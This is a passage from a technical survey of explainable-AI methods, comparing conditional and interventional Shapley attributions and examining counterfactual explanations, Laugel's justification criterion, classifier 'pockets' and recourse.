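Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same four cells to argue for the interventional version. Their model outputs the first feature and does not use the second, and they object that the conditional version still gives the second feature an attribution of 1/4.

Their argument separates a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, even if nobody knows whether income affects debt or debt affects income in the real world. To find the effect of one input, we should set it to a value and leave the others as they were. If we only observe that the first input is 1, we also learn that the second is 1, so averaging over such cases mixes the effects of both inputs. Setting the first input removes this dependence, and the resulting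 average is exactly the interventional *v*(*S*).

On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP by their approximation rather than by the conditional average it approximated. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of that average.

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi reached a similar conclusion from an axiom they call Dummy. As *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports it, a feature must get zero if changing its value never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. The conditional version breaks this rule, even though Shapley's theorem guarantees zero for a player who contributes nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this is not a contradiction, because the theorem applies to the game defined by *v*, and in the conditional game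 the second column does contribute. Adding it first raises *v* from 1/2 to 1, because it reveals the value of the column that the model uses.

Weaker dependence also moves credit to unused features in conditional attributions. Suppose a model takes *x*₁ and *x*₂ as inputs and returns *x*₁. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. When both equal 1, the interventional attributions are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, and the conditional ones are 0.55 and 0.45.

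Conditional attributions also depend on how many columns record the same thing. If the clinic had entered its test result in ten columns, each would get 1/20, and an analyst looking for features with large attributions might overlook the test. For a classifier that copies one of these columns, the interventional version would still give that column 1/2.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel propose a weaker requirement, that a feature should get zero if the model doesn't use it and it is statistically independent of the features that matter to the model. The clinic's second column could then get credit. They argue that Shapley attribution and LIME can fail to identify locally important features even when all features are independent. The two Shapley versions agree when features are independent, so choosing between them would not help.

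### The case for staying with the data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, question whether it means much to say that a model uses a feature. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is zero for every real case, we can add or subtract it anywhere in the model's formula without changing any real prediction. Subtracting it from *x*₁ gives *x*₂, which turns the classifier that copies the first feature into the one that copies the second. Conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on the data, but interventional ones can differ. A developer could use this freedom to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

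The Dummy axiom has the same weakness when read as a statement about behavior on real data. It depends on whether changing a feature can change the output for any values of the other features, including values that never occur together. No set of patient records could show that the classifier that copies the first column ignores the second. This is still a fact about the program, and it can matter in practice. Deleting the second column would break a classifier that copies it but not one that copies the first.

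Frye and colleagues also show that if *f* returns the true probability of class *y*, the conditional *v*(*S*) is the probability of *y* given the known features. The conditional attributions then describe how much each feature helps to predict the class, and they depend only on the data.

They tested this with a random forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from ten yes/no features, such as whether they had used ecstasy. They trained another forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over people. This agreement supports the conditional version as a summary of the data, but it is also a reason for auditors to be cautious, because an explanation that other models can reproduce doesn't reveal much about the particular model under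 audit.

In another experiment, where the correct explanation was known, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which scores cases by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, identified every outlier.

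An explanation counted as correct if the first five features had the five largest attributions. About a quarter of the interventional explanations failed this test with the least noise, and about two thirds failed with the most. The conditional explanations failed far less often. Frye and colleagues knew the exact data distribution, so their conditional attributions contained no error from estimating it.

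They attribute the interventional errors to uncontrolled model behavior away from the data, but that is only part of the explanation. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from another case. About half the time, that case has the opposite hidden value, so the combined row mixes readings of 0 and 1. Such a row is an outlier, and a forest that flags it is correct. The interventional version can therefore give a misleading explanation even when the model's answers in the empty region are right. The standard of correctness also favors the conditional version, because it is based on which features break the pattern in the data, not on which inputs the forest responds to.

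Frye and colleagues report another problem with averaging attributions over many cases. They average each feature's attributions to the probability of the true class, which is meant to show how much of the model's accuracy the feature accounts for. For a neural network that classified abalone as young or old from eight closely related measurements, the interventional version gave one feature a large negative average, which would suggest that the feature makes the network less accurate. All the conditional averages were positive. The negative average may correctly describe the network's behavior on mixed-up abalone, but it doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to the network's accuracy on real ones.

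### Does the purpose decide?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two versions depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data, because the interventional version is "true to the model" and the conditional version is "true to the data". They support this with three studies of linear models. For such models, the interventional attribution is βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean. For the conditional attributions, they assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution.

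The first study used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. The interventional version gave body-mass index zero credit. The conditional version gave it substantial credit and reduced the credit of the other features. Adding body-mass index to the list of features therefore changed the conditional explanation, even though the model and its predictions stayed the same.

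Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional attributions when a lender excludes a sensitive feature from a model, because they can show that the remaining features carry the same information. They acknowledge that simply checking correlations can show this too. Their study illustrates how the versions differ, but it has no correct answer to judge them against.

In the second study, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers on the LendingClub website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order, and recorded how fast the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

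The measure guarantees this result. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features. Setting feature *i* to its mean lowers them by βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional attribution, so no other ranking can produce a larger fall at any step. The study therefore confirms that interventional attributions predict the effect of changing one input at a time, but it doesn't test whether they would help a real applicant. Applicants can't change their age, which is one of the features, and other features may change together. For example, an applicant who borrows less may also have a lower monthly payment.

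The third study tested how well attributions identify causal genes. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. A random ranking would put about four causal genes in the first hundred. Both versions did better than chance, and at each position in the list the conditional ranking had included more of the causal genes up to that point.

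The conditional version has an advantage here because a lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. If the lasso drops the causal gene, the interventional version gives that gene zero attribution, while the conditional version still gives it some. But the conditional version also gives attribution to genes that are only correlated with a causal one. Whether it helps on balance depends on how the genes are correlated, and this study tested only one dataset.

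Changing the model can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the study with an elastic net, whose penalty tends to keep correlated genes together. The model spread weight across those genes, so the interventional attributions spread credit across them too. A biologist can therefore use attributions that are true to the model and still learn about the data, provided that the model does not pick arbitrarily among correlated genes.

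The studies support the view that different questions need different attributions. They are weaker evidence about which version is better, because the loan measure rewards changes to single inputs and the gene measure rewards sharing credit with correlated features. Choosing the interventional version for an audit also doesn't make the queries realistic. A linear model applies the same coefficients to real and impossible borrowers, but a flexible model's attributions would again depend on its predictions in regions without data.

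### What an attribution rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much a person learns about a model from an explanation. They start with a class of functions known to contain the model, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. They keep the functions that make the same prediction as the model for the case being explained, then narrow these to the ones that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second group is less able to fit random labels than the first.

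They measure this ability by Rademacher complexity,

*R*ₙ = E[max (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ)],

where *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are cases drawn from the data distribution and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin. The maximum is over all functions in the group (strictly a supremum, since there may be no single best function). For functions with values between −1 and 1, a group that can match every pattern of coin tosses scores 1. A group with only one function scores 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. The cases come from the data distribution, so behavior in regions without data has no effect on the score.

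One of the paper's examples shows how interventional attributions can be uninformative. A grid divides a square into *k* by *k* cells, and all the data lie evenly along the diagonal. The functions are constant within each cell, have values between −1 and 1, and average zero over the data. For a case *x* on the diagonal, let *r* be the function's average over all cells with the same first feature, and *c* its average over all cells with the same second feature. Then *v*({1}) = *r* and *v*({2}) = *c*, so

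φ₁ = (*f*(*x*) + *r* − *c*)/2 and φ₂ = (*f*(*x*) + *c* − *r*)/2.

Someone who already knows the prediction *f*(*x*) learns only the difference *r* − *c* from the attributions. The diagonal cell that contains *x* counts equally toward *r* and *c*, so it cancels. In a 10 by 10 grid, the difference depends only on 18 empty cells. The model could behave in any permitted way in the other nine diagonal cells and still have the same attributions, so the explanation gives no information about how the model treats other real cases.

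The theorem concerns the interventional version, but the conditional version does no better in this example. Each feature determines the other, so both attributions are *f*(*x*)/2, which anyone who knows the prediction can calculate. The conditional version does not depend on empty cells, but its attributions may add no information beyond the prediction.

If there are data in every part of the square, interventional attributions are informative, given a large enough sample. The paper's proof relies on the sum of the attributions: anyone who knows the prediction for *x* can work out the average prediction from this sum. In the diagonal example, everyone already knows that the average is zero, so the two results differ in more than where the data lie. If the average were unknown, people could work it out from the sum there too. But the division of credit between the features, which is usually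 what people want from an attribution, would still give no information about real cases.

The paper also proves that interventional attributions are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the data fill the whole space. This result comes from the trees' flexibility, not from regions without data. The attributions for *x* depend on the average prediction and on the model's outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*. A deep enough tree can enclose each sampled case in a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs, so it can fit any labels on the sample and still produce the required attributions. A tree of depth at most *K* has at most 2^*K* leaves and can't do this for a large sample, so limiting the depth makes the attributions informative.

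An explanation can be uninformative in this sense and still be true. The copying classifier's attributions of 1/2 and 0 correctly describe its formula, although they reveal nothing about its predictions for patients. The definition is also all or nothing, since even a tiny reduction in complexity makes an explanation informative. Training is more likely to produce some trees than others, so someone who knows how a developer trained a model may learn more from its attributions. The theorems suggest that developers should disclose facts such as a limit on a tree's depth along with the explanation.

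### Compromises, and the errors they bring

There are rarely enough real cases to compute the conditional version from them alone. With 20 yes/no features, there are more than a million possible combinations, so a dataset may contain no other case that shares all the known values. With continuous features, exact matches hardly ever occur.

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces exact matches with similar cases. Chen and colleagues describe it as adding a measure of similarity to the observed distribution. A strict standard of similarity leaves few cases to average over, while a loose one includes cases that differ in relevant ways. If every case counts as similar to every other, *v*(*S*) is the same for all sets *S*, and no feature gets any credit.

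Frye and colleagues tried two ways of learning the conditional averages with neural networks. The first learns to generate realistic values for the absent features. The second learns *v*(*S*) directly by predicting the model's output when some inputs are hidden. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of *v*(*S*). The table includes the interventional averages for comparison.

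| Data | Interventional | Generated values | Direct prediction | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

By definition, the exact conditional average has the lowest possible score, so the table is not independent evidence against the interventional version. The table does show how good the estimates are. For drug use, generated values closed only about half the gap between the interventional and exact scores, while direct prediction closed nearly all of it. For the other datasets, the remaining error is unknown. Direct prediction also requires training a second network for each model, and that network has its own inductive bias.

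Software can make it unclear which version an analyst is using. An early form of Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, was meant to approximate the conditional version. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the interventional ones, with extra credit for the most predictive feature. They explain that the method favors features on which the trees split early.

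Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to combine the two versions. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in absent features as the interventional version does, but ignores any resulting input outside a chosen region *Z*. This region might contain all inputs above a certain probability density, or it might be the densest part of the space that holds 99.9% of the data. A second classifier, trained to recognize inputs in *Z*, can identify which inputs to keep.

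The paper proves that if two models differ by at most δ everywhere in *Z*, their values of *v*(*S*) also differ by at most δ. Among the methods that average a model's outputs and have a bound of this kind, ManifoldShap uses the input distribution closest to the interventional one. A smaller *Z* protects better against artifacts but changes the interventional attributions more. When *Z* includes every possible input, ManifoldShap is identical to the interventional method.

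In the clinic example, *Z* would contain only the two occupied cells. Once one feature is set to 1, the method ignores any input where the other is 0, so *v*({1}) and *v*({2}) are both 1. Every classifier again gets (1/4, 1/4), as in the conditional version. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes the model's response less well when the data occupy a thin part of the input space, which is where the interventional version most needs correcting.

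They tested the method with two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true rule that used only the first. An altered model matched this rule in a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data and produced very different outputs elsewhere. The table shows how often, in 500 cases, each method wrongly ranked the second feature above the first.

| Method | True rule | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | Over 50% |
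| Conditional | Over 30% | Not stated |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

ManifoldShap did best on the altered model, but restricting the queries gave it a 4% error on the true rule. Its error rose to 10% on the altered model. By the paper's theorem, the attributions could not have changed if the method had queried only inputs where the two models agreed, so either some queries fell outside that region or random sampling affected the result. The comparison treated the interventional attribution of the true rule as correct, which puts the conditional version at a disadvantage.

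Another compromise, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies the model's output by the probability density of each input, so unlikely inputs have little effect. It therefore explains the product rather than the model. Taufiq and colleagues illustrate this with two independent, normally distributed features and the model exp(*x*₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−*x*₁²/2), which cancels the model. The product depends only on *x*₂, so when the method averages over the data, it gives *x*₁ an attribution of zero, although *x*₁ is the only feature the model uses.

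*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes using the rules of a database to exclude impossible inputs. In one example, a model rejects a 35-year-old's loan application. The table has columns for age and life stage, and age completely determines life stage. Ordinary SHAP combines the applicant's age with other people's life stages, creating 35-year-olds in the "older" group. It ranks life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of +0.23. When RelShap excludes these combinations, the attribution for life stage falls to zero and age becomes the most important feature.

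The zero is reasonable if the question is what life stage adds for someone who already knows the applicant's age, but it is misleading as a description of the model. Interventional attributions are zero for any feature the model doesn't use, so the original +0.23 shows that this model uses life stage. The conditional version can credit a feature the model doesn't use, and here restricting the calculation to possible inputs gives life stage no credit even though the model uses it.

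Lee and colleagues point out that a conditional method is only as true to the data as its estimate of the distribution, because any error in the estimate carries over into the attributions. Their method avoids estimating the whole distribution, but it infers some of its rules from the data. In the loan example, an optional setting traces each row back to the original records. Only one applicant is 35, so fixing the age at 35 also fixes the employment status as self-employed and the transaction total at 119. The setting treats a coincidence in a small table as a rule about which applicants are possible, though other 35-year-olds could have different jobs and a larger table might well include one.

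## Audits of trained classifiers: counterfactual examples that no training data support

A counterfactual example is a single input, so it is easier to check for artifacts than an attribution is. We can check whether any training data support the class that the classifier gives it. Laugel and colleagues turned this check into a criterion and used it to audit classifiers trained on artificial and real data.

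### A path back to a training example

They call a counterfactual example *e* justified if a continuous path, which may bend, joins it to a correctly classified training example *a* and the classifier predicts the same class all along the path. In symbols, there must be a continuous function *h* from the interval [0, 1] to the input space with *h*(0) = *a*, *h*(1) = *e* and *f*(*h*(*t*)) = *f*(*e*) for every *t*, where *f* is the classifier. A counterfactual example in the random forest's small red square in the iris map is unjustified if the square contains no red flower, because every path out of the square crosses blue.

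The reasoning is that someone who trusts the classifier at *a* can extend that trust along the path to *e*, since the prediction never changes. Laugel (2020) acknowledges that this assumes the training data are correctly labeled, in a doctoral thesis that extends the work, *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*.

A program can't check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues also give a discrete version that replaces the path with a chain of inputs *e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*_*N*. The chain starts at *e*, ends at *a*, and has steps shorter than a chosen length ε. The classifier must return the same class for every input in the chain, but the inputs between *e* and *a* need not occur in the data. If ε is too large, a step can jump over a strip of the other class. Suppose a classifier with one feature returns blue between 0.4 and 0.6 and red elsewhere.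 With ε = 0.5, a chain can go from a red input at 0.3 to a red training example at 0.7 in one step, but with ε = 0.1, no chain can cross the blue strip.

### Searching the neighborhood of one case

Laugel and colleagues' audit, Local Risk Assessment, examines the area around one case at a time. It needs the training data but no particular explanation method. For example, a blue case *x* with two features might have its nearest correctly classified red training example, *a*₀, 1 unit away and the next nearest, *a*₁, 1.4 units away.

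1. Draw a circle around *x* that passes through *a*₀. Since *a*₀ is itself a justified counterfactual, there is no need to look farther away for one.
2. Choose 1,000 points uniformly at random inside the circle and run the classifier on them. Suppose it returns red for 200.
3. Group the red points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, set so that two points share a cluster whenever a chain of red points with steps of at most ε connects them. Suppose this gives three clusters: 110 points around *a*₀, 60 points in a region that the circle cuts off on the other side, and 30 points in a small square. The 110 points are justified.
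4. Sample the ring between the distances of *a*₀ and *a*₁ and cluster again. The region with 60 points continues into the ring and reaches *a*₁, so those points are justified too. The square gains no points because blue surrounds it, so its 30 points are unjustified.

If a cluster keeps growing without reaching a training example, the procedure adds more rings, out to the farthest red example. If the cluster still hasn't reached one, it counts as unjustified, as would a red corner far from any red flower.

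The procedure gives two scores for each case. The first is whether any points are unjustified, and here some are. The second, called the risk, is the share of red points in the original circle that are unjustified, here 30/200, or 15%. Because both scores depend on random sampling, Laugel and colleagues average them over ten runs.

They demonstrate the procedure on the half-moons data, which are artificial points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A forest of three trees classified 98% of the test points correctly. But near one blue point, the procedure found a square region that the forest classifies as red even though it contains no red training examples. The thesis reports a risk of 33% for that point.

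### How common the pockets are

For the main audit, Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest of 200 trees on 70% of each of four datasets and ran the procedure on the remaining 30%. The datasets were the iris and half-moons data, the Boston housing data, and ProPublica's records of criminal defendants, which developers use to predict reoffending. They also trained a support vector classifier on the housing data to check that the problem was not limited to random forests.

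| Data and classifier | Test cases with an unjustified pocket nearby | Average risk (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 41% | 0.05% (0.04) |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% (17.1) |
| Housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% (25.2) |
| Housing, support vector | 29% | 6.1% (13.6) |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% (30.8) |

The percentages in the middle column, from 29% to 81%, are the share of cases for which the procedure finds any pocket nearby, however small. They don't give the number of pockets, because many cases can lie near the same one. For the housing data and the support vector classifier, the average risk among cases with a pocket is about 21% (6.1 divided by 0.29). The same calculation gives 33% for the recidivism data.

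The average risk in the iris row can't be right as printed. Laugel and colleagues later tested explanation methods on cases with a risk of at least 25%, and they report results for iris, so at least one flower had a risk that high. The average covers 45 flowers (30% of 150), and that one flower would raise it to at least 0.56%, which is more than the printed figure. The thesis gives the risks for the other datasets as proportions, such as 0.07 for half-moons, so the iris figure is probably a proportion that wasn't converted to a percentage. The average risk would then be 5%.

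The thesis extends the audit to five types of classifier, replaces the iris dataset with one about wine, and adds data on German loan applicants and the popularity of online news articles. The table gives the percentage of test cases with a pocket nearby. XGBoost is a popular form of boosted trees, naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, and nearest neighbors predicts the most common class among the closest training examples.

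| Data | Forest | Support vector | XGBoost | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 37 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine | 21 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Housing | 63 | 29 | 62 | 44 | 25 |
| Credit | 93 | 76 | 93 | 27 | 92 |
| News | 85 | 72 | 86 | 57 | 68 |
| Recidivism | 81 | 50 | 61 | 36 | 73 |

On the housing data, XGBoost and the support vector classifier both had an AUC of 0.97, but 62% of the test cases were near a pocket with no supporting training data for XGBoost, compared with 29% for the support vector classifier.

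A single decision tree has no pockets, or regions assigned to a class without a training example of that class, because each leaf takes its class from the training examples inside it. A forest can have them because it combines its trees' predictions by vote. Suppose two of a forest's three trees each have a red leaf that covers part of a blue area, and the third tree predicts blue throughout that area. Each red leaf contains a red example, but the forest predicts red only where the two leaves overlap, and there may be no examples in the overlap.

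Laugel suspected that overfitting, meaning too close a fit to accidental details of the training data, was a cause. Allowing deeper trees in the forest or a more flexible boundary in the support vector classifier raised the average risk on the housing data. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that copies the class of the single nearest training example overfits heavily and has no pockets. Every region it creates contains the example it copied. A classifier that takes a majority vote of the three nearest examples can create a red pocket between two red examples if blue examples outvote each of them at its own position. On the iris data, such a classifier created pockets and was 98% accurate.

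### Sampling in many dimensions

The percentages for the larger datasets are less certain than those for half-moons, because random points poorly cover a space with many features. In the published paper, the procedure sets ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbor. For 1,000 points in a circle of radius 1, this distance is about 0.1. For 1,000 points in a ball of radius 1 with 13 dimensions, one for each feature of the housing data, it is more than two thirds, and with a million points it would still be above 0.4. A chain with such long steps can jump across a strip of the other class, so the procedure may miss real pockets.

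The procedure can also wrongly report that a region doesn't reach any training example. It samples the same number of points in each new shell (the equivalent of a ring in more dimensions), although the shells can be much larger than the original ball. In 13 dimensions, extending the radius by 10% adds a shell with about two and a half times the ball's volume. The points there may be too sparse to trace the region as far as the training example. Laugel acknowledges that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The thesis shows that the risk levels off as the number of points increases, but only for the half-moons data, which have two features.

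A logistic regression trained on the same data would be a useful control. It has no pockets, so any that the procedure found would be sampling errors. Without that control, the audit is good evidence that pockets exist and that some classifiers have more of them than others, but a figure such as 93% for the credit data could be much too high or much too low.

### How often counterfactual methods land in a pocket

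A pocket matters to someone receiving an explanation only if a counterfactual method returns an input inside it. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on cases with a risk of at least 25%. HCLS searches within a maximum distance of the case for the input with the highest confidence in the other class. Growing Spheres samples inputs from increasingly wide shells around the case until it finds one in the other class. LORE fits a small decision tree to inputs around the case and looks for a way to change the class by altering few features. It normally returns rules, so the researchers modified it to return an example. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that were justified.

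| Data and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, forest | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Half-moons, forest | 83 | 67 | 83 |
| Housing, support vector | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| Housing, forest | 86 | 84 | 100 |
| Recidivism, forest | 94 | 94 | 98 |

So between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified, even though the test included only high-risk cases. In each of these cases, a method that picked at random among the nearby inputs of the other class would have made an unjustified choice at least a quarter of the time. All three methods did better than that on the housing and recidivism data. The two tables don't give enough information to calculate the share of unjustified counterfactuals among all cases, which a company using one of these methods would want to know.

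The thesis reports worse results on harder datasets. On the news data, only 30% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified, compared with 46% for HCLS and 77% for LORE. On the recidivism data, the figure for Growing Spheres fell from 94% in the paper to 70% in the thesis. The thesis split the data differently and tuned its forests, which may explain the drop. The change suggests that the exact percentages depend a good deal on the setup.

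Across the thesis's five datasets, Growing Spheres stayed closest to the original case, with an average distance of 0.90, and 62% of its counterfactuals were justified. HCLS had an average distance of 1.38, with 74% justified, and LORE had an average distance of 1.46, with 92% justified. A method that stops at the first change of class is more likely to stop in a pocket. Laugel and colleagues therefore suggest that methods can reduce the problem by searching farther from the original case. But a more distant counterfactual usually requires a loan applicant to make a larger change.

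HCLS searches for counterfactuals that the classifier labels with high confidence, but it still returned unjustified ones on every dataset. Laugel concludes that the classifier has high confidence in some pockets that no training data support, so a user can't rule them out by checking its probabilities.

### What the criterion lets through

A justified counterfactual can still be unrealistic. The path connecting it to a training example has to stay in one class, but it can cross regions of any size that contain no training data. Logistic regression divides the input space in two with a flat boundary, and a straight line connects any two points on the same side. As long as the classifier correctly classifies at least one training example on each side, every counterfactual is justified, including one with a negative income. The impossible grade averages in Wachter and colleagues' first experiment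 would have counted as justified if they had used such a model.

The clinic example shows the same thing without extreme values. Suppose the two features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the classifier predicts class 1 when the first feature exceeds one half. For a patient at (0,0), the input (1,0) is a counterfactual. A straight path from (1,0) to (1,1) stays in class 1 and ends at real patients, so the counterfactual is justified, although no patient has ever had that combination. If the features can only be 0 or 1, there is no continuous path. Laugel restricts the criterion to numerical features for this reason, which excludes much of what lenders and hospitals record.

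A classifier can also score perfectly on this criterion without having learned much. On the credit data, the classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, yet all its counterfactuals are justified by construction. Even the region around a mislabeled training example counts as justified, because the classifier predicts that example's label there.

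Laugel and colleagues suspected in 2019 that adversarial examples would also count as justified, and Laugel tested this in the thesis. Laugel trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and made 1,000 adversarial examples from test images. For each one, Laugel found the nearest correctly classified training image of the digit that the network wrongly returned, and checked 10,000 points on the straight line between the two. The network assigned all the checked points on each line to the same class, so every adversarial example was justified, although a person would see no relevant difference from the original image.

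This test also shows that the criterion detects isolated pockets, not artifacts in general. A large region can contain many training examples in one part and extend far into empty space in another, and the criterion gives the same result everywhere in that region. It would therefore miss most of the behavior that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence grows along rays that may start among the training examples.

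### Realistic and robust counterfactuals

One way to exclude remote counterfactuals is to measure their distance from the data. In their workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues proposed a proximity score. Let *a* be the nearest training example that the classifier correctly puts in the counterfactual's class, and *b* the nearest other such example to *a*. The score is

*P*(*e*) = *d*(*e*, *a*) / *d*(*a*, *b*).

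A score near 1 means that the counterfactual is about as far from its nearest example as that example is from its own neighbor. The score is a special case of the local outlier factor, a standard measure for finding unusual points in a dataset. For one flower in the iris data, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98. Most HCLS counterfactuals scored below 3, but a minority scored around 14.

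The score can be erratic because it uses a single pair of examples. A counterfactual only 0.1 away from *a* scores 10 if *a* has a near-duplicate 0.01 away, while one 4 units away in empty space scores 0.8 if *a* is an outlier 5 units from its neighbor. Averaging over several neighbors would help, but proximity would not replace the path criterion, since a counterfactual can be close to a red example and still be in a separate pocket. In the workshop paper's example with two small red regions, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to a suitable training example.

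Another approach restricts the search itself. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, first train a generative model, a network *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic input. They then look for the *z* that minimizes

𝓛(*x*, *G*(*z*)) + λ ℓ(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y*′),

where 𝓛 measures the difference from the original case *x*, and ℓ is the classifier's loss for the desired class *y*′. This resembles Wachter and colleagues' formula, except that the search can only visit inputs the generative model produces. In a toy example with data on a parabola, an ordinary adversarial search left the curve on its way to the other class, while the new search followed it.

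Joshi and colleagues used the method to compare two classifiers that told black hair from blond in photographs of faces. The first was trained on all available faces with either hair color, and the second only on black-haired men and blond women. They generated a counterfactual for each face and used a separate network to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed along with the hair color. Apparent gender changed for 17% of the faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second, so the method detected the second classifier's reliance on gender.

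The 17% is harder to interpret. The first classifier may also rely somewhat on gender. But if most blond people in the photographs are women, the generative model may tend to produce a woman whenever the search targets blond hair, whatever the classifier does. Conditional Shapley attributions have a similar ambiguity.

When real examples of the two classes lie far apart, the decision boundary runs through the gap between them, and a search that stops as soon as the class changes will return an input in that gap. A generative model doesn't necessarily prevent this. If its input *z* can vary continuously, its output usually does too, so it must produce something in between on the way from one class to the other. A realistic counterfactual would have to lie well beyond the boundary, among the examples of the other class, so it would no longer be the smallest change that alters the prediction.

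Robustness is a separate requirement. Maragno (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, starts from the usual problem of finding the closest input *x* whose score *h*(*x*) is at least a threshold τ. A person may not be able to reach that exact input, so the robust version looks for a whole region of counterfactuals. If the region is a ball of radius ρ, the condition becomes

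*h*(*x* + *s*) ≥ τ for every change *s* of length at most ρ.

This condition uses no training data. It rules out any pocket too small to contain the ball, as well as narrow regions that do contain data. It still allows a large pocket in a far corner and the negative income in a logistic regression.

A method can avoid the classifier's artifacts by choosing counterfactuals from the training data without using the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that for one such method it is unclear whether the deployed classifier would assign the counterfactuals to the desired class. An applicant could therefore follow realistic advice and be turned down again.

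### When the artifact decides the case

That drawback leads to a serious objection to avoiding artifacts at all. Many people want a counterfactual for recourse, meaning a way to change a decision that went against them. Suppose a lender's forest refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000. With the applicant's other features unchanged, it approves incomes of £45,000 and above, and also incomes between £31,000 and £32,000, a pocket that no training data support. If the applicant gets a raise to £31,500 and applies again, they will receive the loan. A lender that advises this applicant to earn £45,000 is withholding the easier option and giving a false account of its own system.

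The objection is correct that a post-hoc method explains a classifier's decisions, and Laugel accepts this even where the results look absurd. In one experiment, Growing Spheres had to turn an 8 into a 9 for a classifier that distinguished the two. It returned a noisy 8 with altered pixels scattered around the picture. Laugel calls this consistent with the method's purpose, because those pixels did influence the classifier, and suggests that the result may reveal an inaccuracy in the classifier's boundary. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) similarly says that counterfactuals found with adversarial techniques can explain how a model behaves but typically don't explain the phenomenon it models.

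According to that paper, explanations of the model should also become explanations of the phenomenon as the training data grow and the model converges to the truth. This can hold only on the support. More data from the same distribution would eventually remove the lender's pocket if applicants with such combinations of income and other features do occur, but would never correct the model's answer for a combination that doesn't occur.

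Whether the applicant should rely on the pocket depends on how long it will last. Lenders retrain their models, and even a new random seed can change many answers, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. If the raise takes a year, the new model may refuse the applicant at £31,500. The applicant could also overshoot the pocket and be refused again at £32,500. But an applicant who can reapply to the same model tomorrow can avoid both problems. The strength of this reply depends on how many pockets survive retraining and whether justified counterfactuals survive more often, which Laugel's experiments did not measure.

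Another reply is that the real outcome might not match the prediction. The lender has no evidence that people like this applicant repay at £31,500, and a default harms both sides. The reply is even stronger in medicine. A loan applicant wants approval, so changing the classifier's answer is enough. But a patient wants to be healthy, and a treatment that moves the patient's measurements into a pocket that a diagnostic classifier labels "healthy" may change only the label.

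A justified counterfactual does not guarantee the outcome either, because the path criterion connects it to some evidence about the class but doesn't establish cause and effect. Training examples near £45,000 may show that people with that income usually repay, but not that a raise would make this applicant repay. The income may just accompany something else that affects repayment, such as a stable job.

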